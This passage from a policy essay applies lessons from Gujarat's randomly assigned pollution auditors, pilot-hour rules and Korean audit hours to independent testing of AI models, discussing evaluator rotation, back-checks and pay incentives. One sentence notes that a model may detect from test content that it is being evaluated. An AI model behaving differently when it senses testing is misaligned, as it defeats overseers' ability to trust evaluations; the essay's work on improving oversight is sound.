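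European airlines have a very good safety record, and they can hire first officers with a few hundred flight hours, who have usually taken an intensive course designed for airline work. Training and supervision differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that 1,500 hours are not essential. The union and the airlines both have a financial interest in the dispute, because a high minimum makes pilots scarce, which helps their wages and makes recruiting more expensive.

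### What carries over to AI testing

The easiest lesson to apply is to change who chooses and pays the auditor. AI developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the evaluators. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms could do the work, because few organisations can examine a leading AI company's models and an evaluator needs time to learn each company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive, as in financial auditing. An evaluator could, for example, stay with one developer for two or three years and then move to another, with neither side choosing the match.

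Back-checks would also work for many of the figures developers publish. A second team could rerun a random sample of tests on the same version of a model, with the same instructions and tools, and compare the results. It could also check the logs behind claimed red-teaming hours. Developers would have to preserve the tested version, because a model may change more in 10 days than a textile plant does.

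But such a check would confirm only that the original test was reported accurately. It would not reveal a danger that the test wasn't designed to find. In Gujarat, both teams used the same standard methods to measure pollutants that everyone agreed were harmful, and the law set a limit for each. AI evaluators have no agreed measure of the risk a model poses. If one evaluator finds that a model can help plan a cyberattack and another doesn't, the second may have used weaker tools or asked the wrong questions.

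This makes the Gujarat scheme's pay for accuracy especially difficult to copy in AI evaluation. The scheme could reward auditors for agreeing with the back-check because the back-check was a good measure of actual pollution. Evaluators paid to agree with each other about a model's risk would have a reason to choose the same familiar tests and avoid unusual findings. A bonus for finding a serious problem that others can reproduce would be safer, though it would not reward evaluators who correctly conclude that a model is harmless.

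Unannounced visits also have no exact equivalent in AI evaluation. An evaluator can keep the date of a test secret from the developer's staff, but the model may still detect from the content that it is being tested. Checking records of how the model behaved in ordinary use would come closer to Gujarat's surprise visits, but it would require access to private data, and the evaluator would still have to decide which behaviour was dangerous.

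Gujarat's extra inspections are a reason not to simply ask for more tests. Evaluators with inside access, such as METR's team at Anthropic, can choose better targets, but they might overlook problems that nobody in the company suspects. Keeping a small random sample of checks would therefore be sensible. In South Korea, extra audit hours seemed to help most where audits had been short. This fits the invented quota example, in which a minimum number of hours improved testing only at the negligent firm.
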